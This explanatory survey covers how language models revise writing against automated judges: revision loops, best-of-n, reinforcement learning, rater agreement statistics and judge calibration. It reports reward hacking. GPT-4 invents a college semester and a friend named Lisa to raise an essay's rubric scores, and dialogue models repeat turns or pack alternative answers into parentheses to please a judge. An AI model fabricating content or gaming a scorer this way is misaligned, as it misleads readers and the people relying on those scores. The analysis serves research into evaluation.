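# Revising text against automated judges of writing quality

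## The revision loop and its parts

In revision against an automated judge, one language model writes or rewrites a text, a second scores it, and a rule based on the scores determines what happens to the text next. People use the method to polish essays, stories, marketing copy and reports without a human reading every draft, and AI developers use the same kind of score to train models to write. The scores are cheap and quick to produce, but it is harder to tell whether they match what human readers value, and a single essay is enough to show why.

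A person wrote the essay, which comes from a collection of personal college application essays that Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used as starting texts in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. It opens with the thought that everyone longs to be happy, then encourages readers to learn from mistakes, move on and forget what other people think. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, served as both judge and writer. As judge, it scored the essay from 1 to 10 on several qualities and wrote comments. As writer, it revised the essay in response to those comments. This cycle ran five times.

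The essay first scored 6 for style, depth, details and originality, and 8 for grammar and punctuation. According to the comments, it read a little like a list of advice and needed specific examples or personal anecdotes. The first rewrite added metaphors comparing happiness to an "elusive butterfly" and then to a pair of tinted glasses. Its scores rose to between 7 and 9, but according to the comments, it still needed anecdotes. The second rewrite included one about a lonely semester at college and a line from Seneca. It scored mostly 9s, with a comment that more anecdotes would help further. The third rewrite added a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer who had "learned to dance in the rain", and scored 10 in every category. There was almost no room for improvement in the scores over the next two rounds, but the prose grew more ornate, and the last version ends with the image of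 a symphony on the strings of our minds.

The original essay contains no college semester and no Lisa. GPT-4 made them up.

### What passes between the parts

The writer is the model that drafts or rewrites the text (papers also call it the generator, author or policy), and the judge is the model that scores it. The same model can fill both roles under different instructions, as it did in Pan and colleagues' study. They showed both the writer and the judge a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The rubric has four headings (style, depth, details and conventions) and describes what earns each band of marks. In the sample transcripts, the judge also scores originality.

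That rubric explains much of what happened to the happiness essay. The top band for details mentions vivid detail and metaphoric language, which explains the butterfly. The heading for depth mentions connections between belief and experience, which explains the semester. The version with the imaginary friend got 10 for style, even though the top band for style also calls for honest writing. The judge had only the essay's text, which doesn't show whether the friend was real.

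In each round, the judge receives the rubric, the current version and some record of earlier rounds, and returns scores and comments. The scores let a program compare versions, while the comments guide the rewriting, since a 6 for depth doesn't show the writer what to change. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-copied version of the loop, prompts the judge to identify particular phrases and propose a concrete change to them. The writer then receives the text, the feedback and the history of earlier versions, and produces the next version.

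The remaining part is the rule for keeping or discarding a version. Pan and colleagues replaced each version with the next, whatever the new one scored. Their prompts also encouraged changes by telling the judge to make suggestions even when the essay was good and warning the writer against merely copying the essay out. In a second essay from the same paper, a student who led a school choral speaking team signed off with a joke, asking whether they had mentioned that the team got into the top three. The joke survived three rewrites. The fourth dropped it and added sentences about nurturing individual talents and fostering a sense of belonging, and the procedure had no way to return to an earlier version.

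Other loops are more conservative. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop at Meta in which an AI agent built and revised test problems for other AI systems. Each revision started from the best version accepted so far. If the judges rejected a revision, or if the problems had become easier, the agent went back to that version and tried again. Other loops use a pass mark. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a feature, sold to software developers, in which a grader checks the work against the customer's rubric. It returns either "satisfied" or "needs_revision" and explains which criteria failed. The limit is three rounds by default, and the customer can set it as high as twenty. The grader works in a separate context so that the writer's reasoning does not influence it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes one customer, the writing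 service Spiral, which scores every draft against a set of editorial principles and the user's own voice, and delivers only the drafts that pass.

Keeping the best version should usually work better than keeping the latest, but it relies more on the judge's scores. In the choral speaking essay, the second and third rewrites are identical, yet the judge gave the second 9 for depth and 9 for details, and the third 8 and 7. This made no difference to the result because the text was the same, but a gap of that size could decide which of two different drafts is kept.

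### Three ways to press on a score

Optimisation pressure is how hard a process searches for high scores. Repeatedly rewriting a single text, as above, is one way to apply it, and each round adds more. Because each version starts from the one before, small changes in a favoured direction accumulate. Five rounds took the happiness essay from plain advice to a symphony, a change that probably no one would have asked for in a single step.

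Best-of-n involves no revision. The writer produces n separate drafts from the same prompt, the judge scores each, and a program keeps the draft with the highest score. The writer receives no comments or scores. Raising n selects more strongly for high scores, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, raised it as far as 60,000. The method is still restrained because it can find an unusual draft but cannot build on it, so every candidate is something the writer could have produced unaided.

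The third way changes the writer itself through reinforcement learning. The learner acts, receives a score, and adjusts so that actions that earned high scores become more likely. It is never shown a correct answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat learning to hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It gets one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. At first it switches at random. Over many trials, it learns to heat a cold room and leave a warm one alone, because this earns the most points. With a language model, the prompt takes the place of the temperature, a complete piece of text takes the place of the switch, and the whole text receives one score. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that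 determine how probable each next word is.

If a story scores well because of its dialogue and happens to open with the weather, training on that single number makes both somewhat more probable next time. Only a large number of other stories can show that the dialogue, and not the opening, earned the score. *POLARIS* (2026), a method for training small models to write long stories, uses a more detailed judge. At each training step, a strong language model fills in a rubric with a score and supporting evidence for each dimension, but the training still combines the scores into one reward.

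Rewriting and best-of-n change one text and leave the model's weights alone, so a bad result affects only that text. Reinforcement learning changes the weights and therefore everything the model writes afterwards, including texts that no judge will ever score. Developers also combine the methods. In rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as the most basic technique of the family, a reward model (a model trained on people's preferences to score text) picks the best drafts from many, and the developer then trains the writing model to imitate them.

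### Why code and mathematics are different

Loops like these have worked very well on problems with checkable answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, lists some of them: a program can run code against tests, a proof checker such as Lean or Isabelle can check each step of a formal proof, and a game ends in a win or a loss. The score is computed and is the same every time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, adds that flattery can raise the score from a learned scorer but not the result of a test suite.

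The guide makes this conditional on the check matching the goal, and often the check falls a little short. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats passing the public tests for a coding problem as necessary for a correct solution but not sufficient. A sorting function that only stores the answers to the five lists in the test file will pass, but it can't sort any other list. So checkable tasks have their own version of the problem, but once someone finds such a function, everyone agrees it is wrong because it fails on a sixth list.

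No objective test can establish that a paragraph is dull. *StoryAlign* (2026), a paper on reward models for fiction, notes that writing tasks have no standard solution and that judgements of them are subjective. Two good editors can disagree about a phrase without either being wrong.

Some features of a text can be checked, and it makes sense to check them. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a worked example for Anthropic's customers, builds a loop for research briefs in which the grader opens every cited web page and checks every quotation. But a brief can have perfect quotations and still be tedious, badly ordered or beside the point. Anthropic's advice on rubrics has the same limit. It recommends definite criteria, such as whether a file has a price column with numbers in it, because vague criteria produce noisy grades, but definite criteria mostly don't cover what makes people want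 to read on. Anthropic's announcement of the grading feature also offers it for subjective qualities such as brand voice.

### Proxy, reference standard, over-optimisation, reward hacking

A proxy is any automated score that someone uses in place of human judgements of quality. The 6 that GPT-4 gave the happiness essay for style is a proxy for what an admissions reader would think of its style.

A reference standard is the measure that people check a proxy against. For the essays, Pan and colleagues recruited 23 annotators with a background in the humanities, and three of them graded each version using the judge's rubric. Paying annotators $25 an hour gets expensive, so some researchers use a stronger model instead. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model, to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxies on the labels. Because the gold model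 is right by definition, researchers can measure precisely how a proxy departs from it, but they can't tell from this whether either model agrees with a human reader.

Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while quality by the reference standard stalls or falls. Suppose a judge scores four successive versions of an essay 6, 7, 8 and 9, and human graders give the same versions 6, 7, 7 and 5. The first revision improved the essay, but from the second onwards the loop is over-optimising, and someone who sees only the judge's scores has no reason to stop. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised writer may still get high scores from the judge on new prompts, but those scores are an imperfect measure of quality.

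Reward hacking is raising the proxy score through flaws in the proxy rather than through better writing. In the Lisa example, the judge credited the essay with a real-world illustration when the writer had supplied only the appearance of one. A human grader who saw only the finished page might well have believed in Lisa too, and then the reference standard would have missed the hack along with the proxy. Cruder hacks are easier to spot. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), which trained models to reply as people do in conversation, reports replies that repeated the recent turns word for word and replies that packed several alternative answers into parentheses, apparently so that the judge could find one to score highly.

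Researchers define "reward hacking" differently. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, which covers any case where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor results by the true measure. Pan and colleagues apply the term to any significant divergence between the judge's scores and the human ones, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat it as another name for over-optimisation. Distinguishing the two is useful in practice because a person can point to a hack in the text and try to block it, although in the dialogue experiments a reward based on length, added to stop the simpler tricks, introduced new ones. Over-optimisation may leave nothing specific to point to, since each sentence can look acceptable and the only evidence is that the judge's scores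 no longer track the human ones.

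## What human judgements of writing quality measure

Human scores can show that an automated judge has gone wrong only if the raters are responding to something in common. Raters agree about writing quality less than one might expect.

For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 distinguished readers grade the same 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives, and nobody coached them towards a common standard. Every paper received at least five of the nine possible grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31, where 0 means the grades were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly.

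More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or the preferences of individual readers. In the rest, Diederich and colleagues found substantial agreement about the papers' general merit and five "schools of thought", groups of readers whose grades tended to move together. The evidence for general agreement looks stronger than the evidence for the schools. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (1950), a similar, earlier analysis of 20 readers and 38 essays, Torgerson and Green also found a large shared factor, but their three groups of like-minded readers were weak and possibly due to chance.

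The usual remedy for disagreement between raters is to train them. They study one rubric, grade sample essays whose scores are already settled, and discuss the cases where they differ. This removes disagreements that have little to do with the writing, such as one rater never going above 7 while another rarely goes below it. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) describes such disagreements among five professional copy-editors who marked up the same texts. Most were about terminology and how much to mark. For instance, the editors had to settle whether "fluency" meant natural language or correct grammar.

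Training can also raise agreement by getting raters to set aside some of their own reactions. If the rubric doesn't cover tedium, two well-trained raters can both give a tedious essay an 8. People can also agree without a rubric. Thompson's *Criteria for Grading Student Writing Quality* cites later research by Diederich and others in which English teachers consistently agreed when they sorted papers quickly by general impression, but researchers didn't know which qualities had determined the sorting.

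### Quadratic weighted kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same grade, but this flatters raters who give almost everything the same grade. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Essay scoring often uses a version called quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps between grades more heavily than small ones:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

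Here N is the number of possible grades, and Oᵢⱼ is the share of essays to which the first rater gave grade i and the second gave grade j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if both raters kept their own mix of grades but assigned them at random. The (N − 1)² cancels, so the fraction is the average squared gap between the raters' grades divided by the average squared gap expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

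Suppose two raters grade ten essays from 1 to 4:

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Rater B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Graders A and B differ by one point on three essays, so the average squared gap is 0.3. Pairing each of A's grades with each of B's gives an average squared gap of 1.46. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.3/1.46, or 0.79.

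If two other raters each give nine 3s and one 4, with the 4s on different essays, they agree on eight essays out of ten, one more than the first pair. Their average squared gap is 0.2, compared with 0.18 expected by chance, so kappa is −0.11. *Frankentext* (2025), a study of stories stitched together from fragments of other texts, reports raw agreement between 0.67 and 0.97 but low kappas, because most of the labels were the same. A low kappa can mean that the raters see things differently, or only that the texts were too alike to separate. The second explanation is plausible late in a revision loop, when every version is competent and differs only slightly from the last.

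Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), annotators compared texts that a model had written to imitate a particular author. Their agreement was 0.78 on which text better answered the prompt, 0.64 on which was closer to the author's style, and only 0.40 on which would be more useful to someone editing it.

### Where the labels come from

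Professional writers and editors can usually say what is wrong with a passage and where. They are expensive, so studies tend to use few of them. Their tastes may differ from those of the people who buy books, and they may have a stake in the result. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI prose with human prose, and its expert readers had also written the human prose, though none of them judged their own work.

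Paid annotators work to instructions, which makes their labels more uniform. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts, and recruited 11 annotators who had first passed a test in critiquing sample texts. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses some of the pairs, the annotators spent eight hours calibrating on a rubric before scoring texts from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. A pair stayed in the set only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores were at least a point apart. If no one calls a tie, at least two of the three must prefer the same text, so the score gap probably accounts for most of the exclusions. It removes close calls, which a revision loop has to decide once the obvious faults are gone.

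Annotators also read to the end because they are paid to, so their labels don't show where they would otherwise have stopped. Some annotators may also use language models to help produce their labels. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) cites an estimate that 33–46% of crowd workers in one study used language models for writing tasks.

The "ordinary readers" in most experiments are paid too, usually through a recruitment site such as Prolific, but they get no training and give their own reactions. Other readers volunteer. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight very short stories on his blog and asked visitors to rate them and guess which were AI-written. PC Gamer reported in *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* that the visitors preferred the AI stories. These volunteers at least like fantasy, but they don't represent readers in general.

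Votes on a story forum come from people who chose to read the stories and whom no researcher asked for an opinion. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) use 317 million judgements of this kind on 2.8 million texts, including Reddit votes on short stories, magazine editors' picks and book deals. These judgements have consequences for writers, but they also reflect things outside the text. The time of day someone posts a story can affect its votes, for example, so the researchers tested for such influences and tried to remove them. Voters don't give reasons, and a reader who leaves after the second paragraph often leaves no record.

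### When the choice of reader changes the verdict

Chakrabarty and colleagues gave the same assignment to AI models and to writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the main US degree in creative writing. The assignment was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the excerpts in pairs without knowing who had written them.

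When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, MFA readers judging writing quality chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time, while general readers chose it about 57% of the time. The paper reports these results as odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which look more extreme than the percentages because they divide the AI excerpts' odds of winning by the human excerpts' odds. The MFA readers also agreed with each other far more than the general readers did (kappa of 0.41 versus 0.08).

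The researchers then trained ChatGPT further (fine-tuned it) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. After this, both groups preferred the AI excerpts, the MFA readers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. Agreement on quality rose to 0.67 among the MFA readers but remained low among the general readers, at 0.12. So the MFA readers had not been objecting to AI prose as such. Before fine-tuning, they had been less likely to choose excerpts that detection software flagged as AI, and clichés explained about 16% of that effect. General readers didn't mark down flagged excerpts. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long since superseded, so the gap between the groups is more informative than the win rates.

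Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for the same split across earlier studies. They report how often readers preferred the AI text in four of them:

| Readers | Who wrote the human texts | AI text preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | Average writers | 58% |
| Literature students | Writing students | 23% |
| Critics, editors and scholars | The novelist Patricio Pron | 13% |
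| Writing professors, agents and authors | *New Yorker* contributors | 2% |

As the second column shows, the human competition gets stronger as the readers become more expert, so the table can't separate the effect of reader expertise from the effect of stronger competition.

Marco and colleagues also measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length and variation in sentiment, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's choices from them. They then grouped the readers by which features mattered most, without telling the program who was an expert. This produced two groups: one, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability, vocabulary and sentence complexity, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to variety of theme, sentence rhythm and rhetoric, and to emotional movement. This is better evidence for a difference in taste than the totals are, although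 lay readers and experts had mostly read different texts and used different rating scales, which could account for some of the difference.

In *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University studied only general readers. According to *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, and told them, sometimes falsely, who had written it. The ChatGPT stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), and labelling a story as human-written added another 3%. A further 905 people read one story of each kind and tried to pick out the human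 author. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. People with more experience of AI guessed better, but those who reported more expertise in fiction did not.

With 1,682 readers, the study gives quite precise ratings of those six stories. It gives much weaker evidence about human and AI fiction in general, because it included only three stories of each. Strengthening that evidence would require many more stories, such as another fifty, rather than more readers.

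The effect of the labels is better established. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (PsyPost) describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who gave lower ratings when they believed a machine had written the text. *Lit bots beware* (University of Michigan) reports that this bias persisted even when experimenters tried to reduce it. Anyone using human ratings to check an automated judge therefore has to hide who or what wrote each version, or the ratings will partly measure attitudes to AI.

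### Where editors see slop

An overall verdict doesn't show whether readers noticed the same things. To examine this, Shaib and colleagues asked 19 people working in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define "slop", the popular word for generic, low-quality text that seems to come from an AI. They sorted the answers into three themes. Information utility covers density (how much the text conveys for its length) and relevance. Information quality covers factual accuracy and bias. Style quality covers structure (repetition and formulaic patterns), coherence, and tone (including unnatural phrasing, wordiness and needlessly difficult vocabulary).

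Three of the copy-editors then annotated news articles and short answers to search queries. For each text, they first said whether it was slop overall, then highlighted and labelled the offending passages. All three annotated the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that the researchers could measure agreement.

The editors agreed most on where the problems were. Between 64% and 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with the other editor's, depending on the pair. They agreed less on what the problems were. After three rounds of guided discussion, agreement on the sets of labels was between 0.37 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance. Agreement on whether a text was slop was essentially at chance, with kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11.

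Shaib and colleagues caution that the last figures understate agreement because the editors labelled only 36% of articles as slop. But 36% is not very rare, and agreement was still only 0.07 to 0.21 by Gwet's AC₁, a statistic less distorted by uneven labels. The choice of statistic matters more for the individual labels. By AC₁, the editors agreed fairly well on factual errors (0.75), bias (0.73) and density (0.55), but poorly on tone (0.24) and structure (0.15). By kappa, no label scored above 0.18.

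This suggests that someone checking revisions should ask human readers to mark the passages that bother them as well as give a score. Two editors who disagree about the happiness essay as a whole might still both mark the elusive butterfly as a problem.

### Noise or taste

On one view of all this disagreement, a text has a quality that competent readers perceive imperfectly. One reader is tired, another can't stand semicolons, and in an average these quirks cancel out. The 1961 study shows roughly what follows for a proxy. Suppose any two readers correlate at r = 0.31 and everything they don't share is noise. A standard formula then gives the reliability of the average of k readers, meaning how well it would correlate with the average of another k readers like them:

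reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The reliability of the readers' average is 0.57 for three readers and 0.82 for ten. A proxy that tracked the shared quality perfectly would correlate with that average at the square root of its reliability, which is 0.56 for one reader, 0.76 for three and 0.90 for ten. Using more readers raises these limits, which a better proxy can't do.

A model can therefore match people's average better than people match each other. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three raters scored 100 pieces of writing by language models. Their agreement, again on a scale where 0 is chance, ranged from 0.04 for originality to 0.23 for craft. An automated judge's scores still correlated with the raters' average at 0.44 to 0.63. For structure and coherence, the judge reached 0.63, and the formula puts the ceiling at about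 0.66. The calculation is rough, since the judge exceeded the ceiling of 0.32 it gives for originality, but it suggests that a better judge might not have matched these ratings much more closely.

In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models rate scientific figures, the model came within a point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two humans came within a point of each other only 71.5% of the time. The average is easier to match because it varies less than one person's ratings, and the paper warns against calling such results superhuman.

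The creative writing study also provides some of the best evidence for treating disagreement between raters as noise. It compared texts from models given all their instructions at once with texts from models given them in pieces. The raters barely agreed on individual texts, but they still scored the first group higher for craft, by 3.56 to 3.10, and favoured it in 34 of 50 matched pairs. This difference would be hard to explain if their scores reflected only personal taste.

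On the other view, readers want different things, and the average discards that information. If half the readers love ornate prose and half hate it, the average is a middling score that describes none of them. Marco and colleagues take this view, as does *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, which argues that combining annotators' judgements erases places where more than one reading is legitimate. In Il Foglio's report on the Villanova study, the psychologist Cameron Jones says language models learn to become "a sort of average, inoffensive and accommodating individual".

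If this is right, hiring more readers makes the average more precise but does not make it fit any particular reader. With an audience of half MFA readers and half general readers in the first stage of Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, a proxy that always picked the human excerpt would match 73% of the MFA readers' choices and 43% of the general readers', or 58% overall. To do better, the proxy would need each reader's group as an input. It could then pick the human excerpt for MFA readers and the AI excerpt for general readers, and match 65% of choices.

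Small panels can hide how much readers disagree. If 60% of readers would prefer one text in a pair and 40% the other, three readers chosen at random will still be unanimous 28% of the time, and the pair will look easy to judge. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) corrects the error that comes from estimating disagreement over emotion labels from only a few annotators.

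The most direct way to tell whether readers' disagreement is noise or taste is to ask the same readers again some weeks later. It was noise if they contradict their first verdicts and taste if they repeat them. Few studies do this. Diederich and colleagues include both random error and individual preference in the "more than half" of the variation that readers didn't share, and Spangher and colleagues also combine the two in a single term. A model's judgements are easy to repeat, but doing so tells us less. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which repeats each judgement seven times, notes that this averages out random variation but not genuine ambiguity about which text is better.

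Even where readers agree, a judge that works from written criteria may not fully capture their preferences. Spangher and colleagues compared how well programs and rubrics predicted human preferences with how well a model trained directly on the texts and preferences did. In creative writing, humour and peer review, the programs and rubrics captured between 61% and 85% of the preference, doing best on experts' selections and worst on community votes. According to human annotators, the criteria tended to fall short when the work was novel, clearly written and surprising.

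## Language models prompted to judge writing

The simplest automated judge is a general-purpose language model with a set of instructions. It needs no training on human preferences, so anyone who can describe good writing can set one up. It also costs little to run. For *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) made 110,571 calls to twelve such judges, mostly to grade student essays, for about $460.

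### A judging call, step by step

*Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (Harada, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical prompt. It starts by assigning the model the role of a rater for a high-stakes English exam, followed by the exam question, the student's essay and the rubric. It ends with the required answer format, a rationale followed by a rating.

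The model processes all this as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on everything before it, so a rating that follows a rationale depends partly on the rationale. For example, a high rating becomes more probable if the model has just written that the essay gives three well-developed reasons. A program then extracts the rating from the answer.

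Some prompts put the score first. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, asked for a score and then a justification of up to 30 words, so the justification could not affect the score. Sunkavalli capped answers at 100 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Even a rationale that comes before the score can mislead a writer who uses it to revise. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, a paper about a revision tool, warn that such explanations can sound plausible without reflecting what determined the score.

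Chance also affects a judge's scores. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly they favour the most likely tokens. At Sunkavalli's setting of 0.7, the same judge could give the same essay different scores, but this accounted for only 8% of the variation in scores. Averaging the scores from several calls makes the result steadier but doesn't bring it closer to the human score.

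When a rubric has several criteria, a program also has to combine the marks. Bai and colleagues' tool multiplies each mark by a percentage weight, adds the results and divides by the number of levels. Suppose four criteria have weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25, and a text gets 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5. Its overall score is (25 × 3 + 20 × 2 + 30 × 3 + 25 × 3) / 5, or 56 out of 100. Gaining one level adds six points on the 30% criterion but only four on the 20% criterion. The lowest possible score is 20, because every criterion starts at level 1.

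### Whole rubrics, checklists and pairs

The call above is pointwise, meaning that it gives one score to one text. A checklist breaks the judgement into yes-or-no questions and adds up the answers. This may not be more accurate, though it sounds more objective. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared several methods on four sets of expert-graded texts. The simplest method, a single call with the whole rubric, did best, reducing average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline judges.

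Checklists had no consistent advantage, although they may help small models or tasks with many definite items. For subjective tasks such as the 235 school essays in the study, Dev and colleagues instead had a model split the rubric into a tree of weighted subcriteria. The tree consistently did worse than the single rubric. The experts had given each essay one overall grade, which may favour a judge that also gives one overall grade. The judges were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so newer ones might handle the subcriteria better.

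In pairwise judging, the model gets two texts and picks the better one. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) gave the model a prompt that showed two stories and stopped just before the letter of the winner. They read the probabilities the model assigned to "A" and "B" instead of having it write an answer. They repeated this with the stories swapped and averaged the two results. A story that wins with probability 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second scores 0.7.

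Pairwise judging suits revision because the question is usually whether the new version is better than the old one. A judge's harshness affects both versions, so it largely cancels out. But the winner of a pair may still be bad, and a series of winners doesn't show when to stop revising.

### From pairs to a ranking

To rank more than two texts, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each text a positive strength s and assumes that text i beats text j with probability

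P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose a judge compares each pair of three texts 15 times:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A and B | A wins 10, B wins 5 |
| B and C | B wins 10, C wins 5 |
| A and C | A wins 12, C wins 3 |

Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly. They give A a 4/6 chance of beating B, B a 2/3 chance of beating C, and A a 4/5 chance of beating C. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. Real results rarely fit this neatly, so a program looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

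The model can also estimate results for pairs that were never compared. If nobody had compared A with C, the other two results would still imply that A beats C 80% of the time. This saves many calls, since comparing every pair of ten drafts takes 45 calls, or 90 if the judge reads each pair in both orders.

Fitting a single strength to each text from a judge's pairwise choices assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. Suppose the judge picks A over B for its dialogue, B over C for its plot and C over A for its ending, each time by 10 to 5. Every text then has 15 wins, so all three get the same strength even though the judge had a clear preference in every pair. If a text wins every comparison, no finite strength is high enough for it, so programs usually add a small correction.

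Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve on another scale. A player's expected result against an opponent is 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the opponent's rating minus the player's. In the example, A would be 241 points above C. After each game, the player's rating changes by K × (result − expected result), where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If K is 32 and both players start at 1,000, the winner moves to 1,016 and the loser to 984. The order of games affects the ratings, which makes sense for players who improve. A finished draft doesn't change, so it is usually better to fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons at once.

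### Equal correlations, different scores

Most studies check a pointwise judge by correlating its scores with human ones. Sunkavalli's audit shows how much this check can miss. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. It mainly used 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which marks five competencies from 0 to 200 for a total out of 1,000. Twelve judges from four providers scored every essay three times.

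All twelve correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores were up to 219 points apart. Six of them show the pattern:

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
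| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and little is known about the markers. They may have been generous, so the table doesn't show that Sonnet 4.6 is too harsh by 189 points. The 219-point gap between judges doesn't depend on the human scores.

Sunkavalli also tested eleven of the judges on 1,400 English school essays, each scored by two trained raters. The two raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Some of that difference is expected, because eleven averages usually span a wider range than two. On a measure that allows for this, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters.

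Correlation misses these gaps because of how it is calculated:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two raters' scores for essay i, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Subtracting the averages removes any constant difference. Take four essays and two imaginary judges, one as lenient as Llama 3.3 and the other as harsh as Sonnet 4.6:

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 |
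|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
| Lenient judge | 530 | 630 | 730 | 830 |
| Harsh judge | 311 | 411 | 511 | 611 |

The scores in each row differ from that row's average by −150, −50, +50 and +150, so both judges correlate perfectly with the human. With a pass mark of 600, however, the human and the lenient judge pass three essays and the harsh judge passes one. Correlation also divides by the spread of the scores, so a judge that gave these essays 590, 600, 610 and 620 would also correlate perfectly with the human.

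Quadratic weighted kappa falls when one rater is harsher than the other, because it is based on the squared gaps between their grades. But a low kappa doesn't show whether the judge is harsher or ranks the essays differently.

A constant difference between a judge's scores and human scores is harmless in a revision loop that keeps the best of several drafts, because it applies to every draft. It matters a great deal in a loop with a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays, 56% of all essays passed on their human score but failed on their Nova Lite score.

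A judge's harshness may vary with the quality of the essay. On two of the four sets of English essays, judges were relatively generous to weak essays and hard on strong ones, which would make a real improvement look smaller than it was. A third set showed no such pattern, and the pattern reversed on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives.

### New versions and shared impressions

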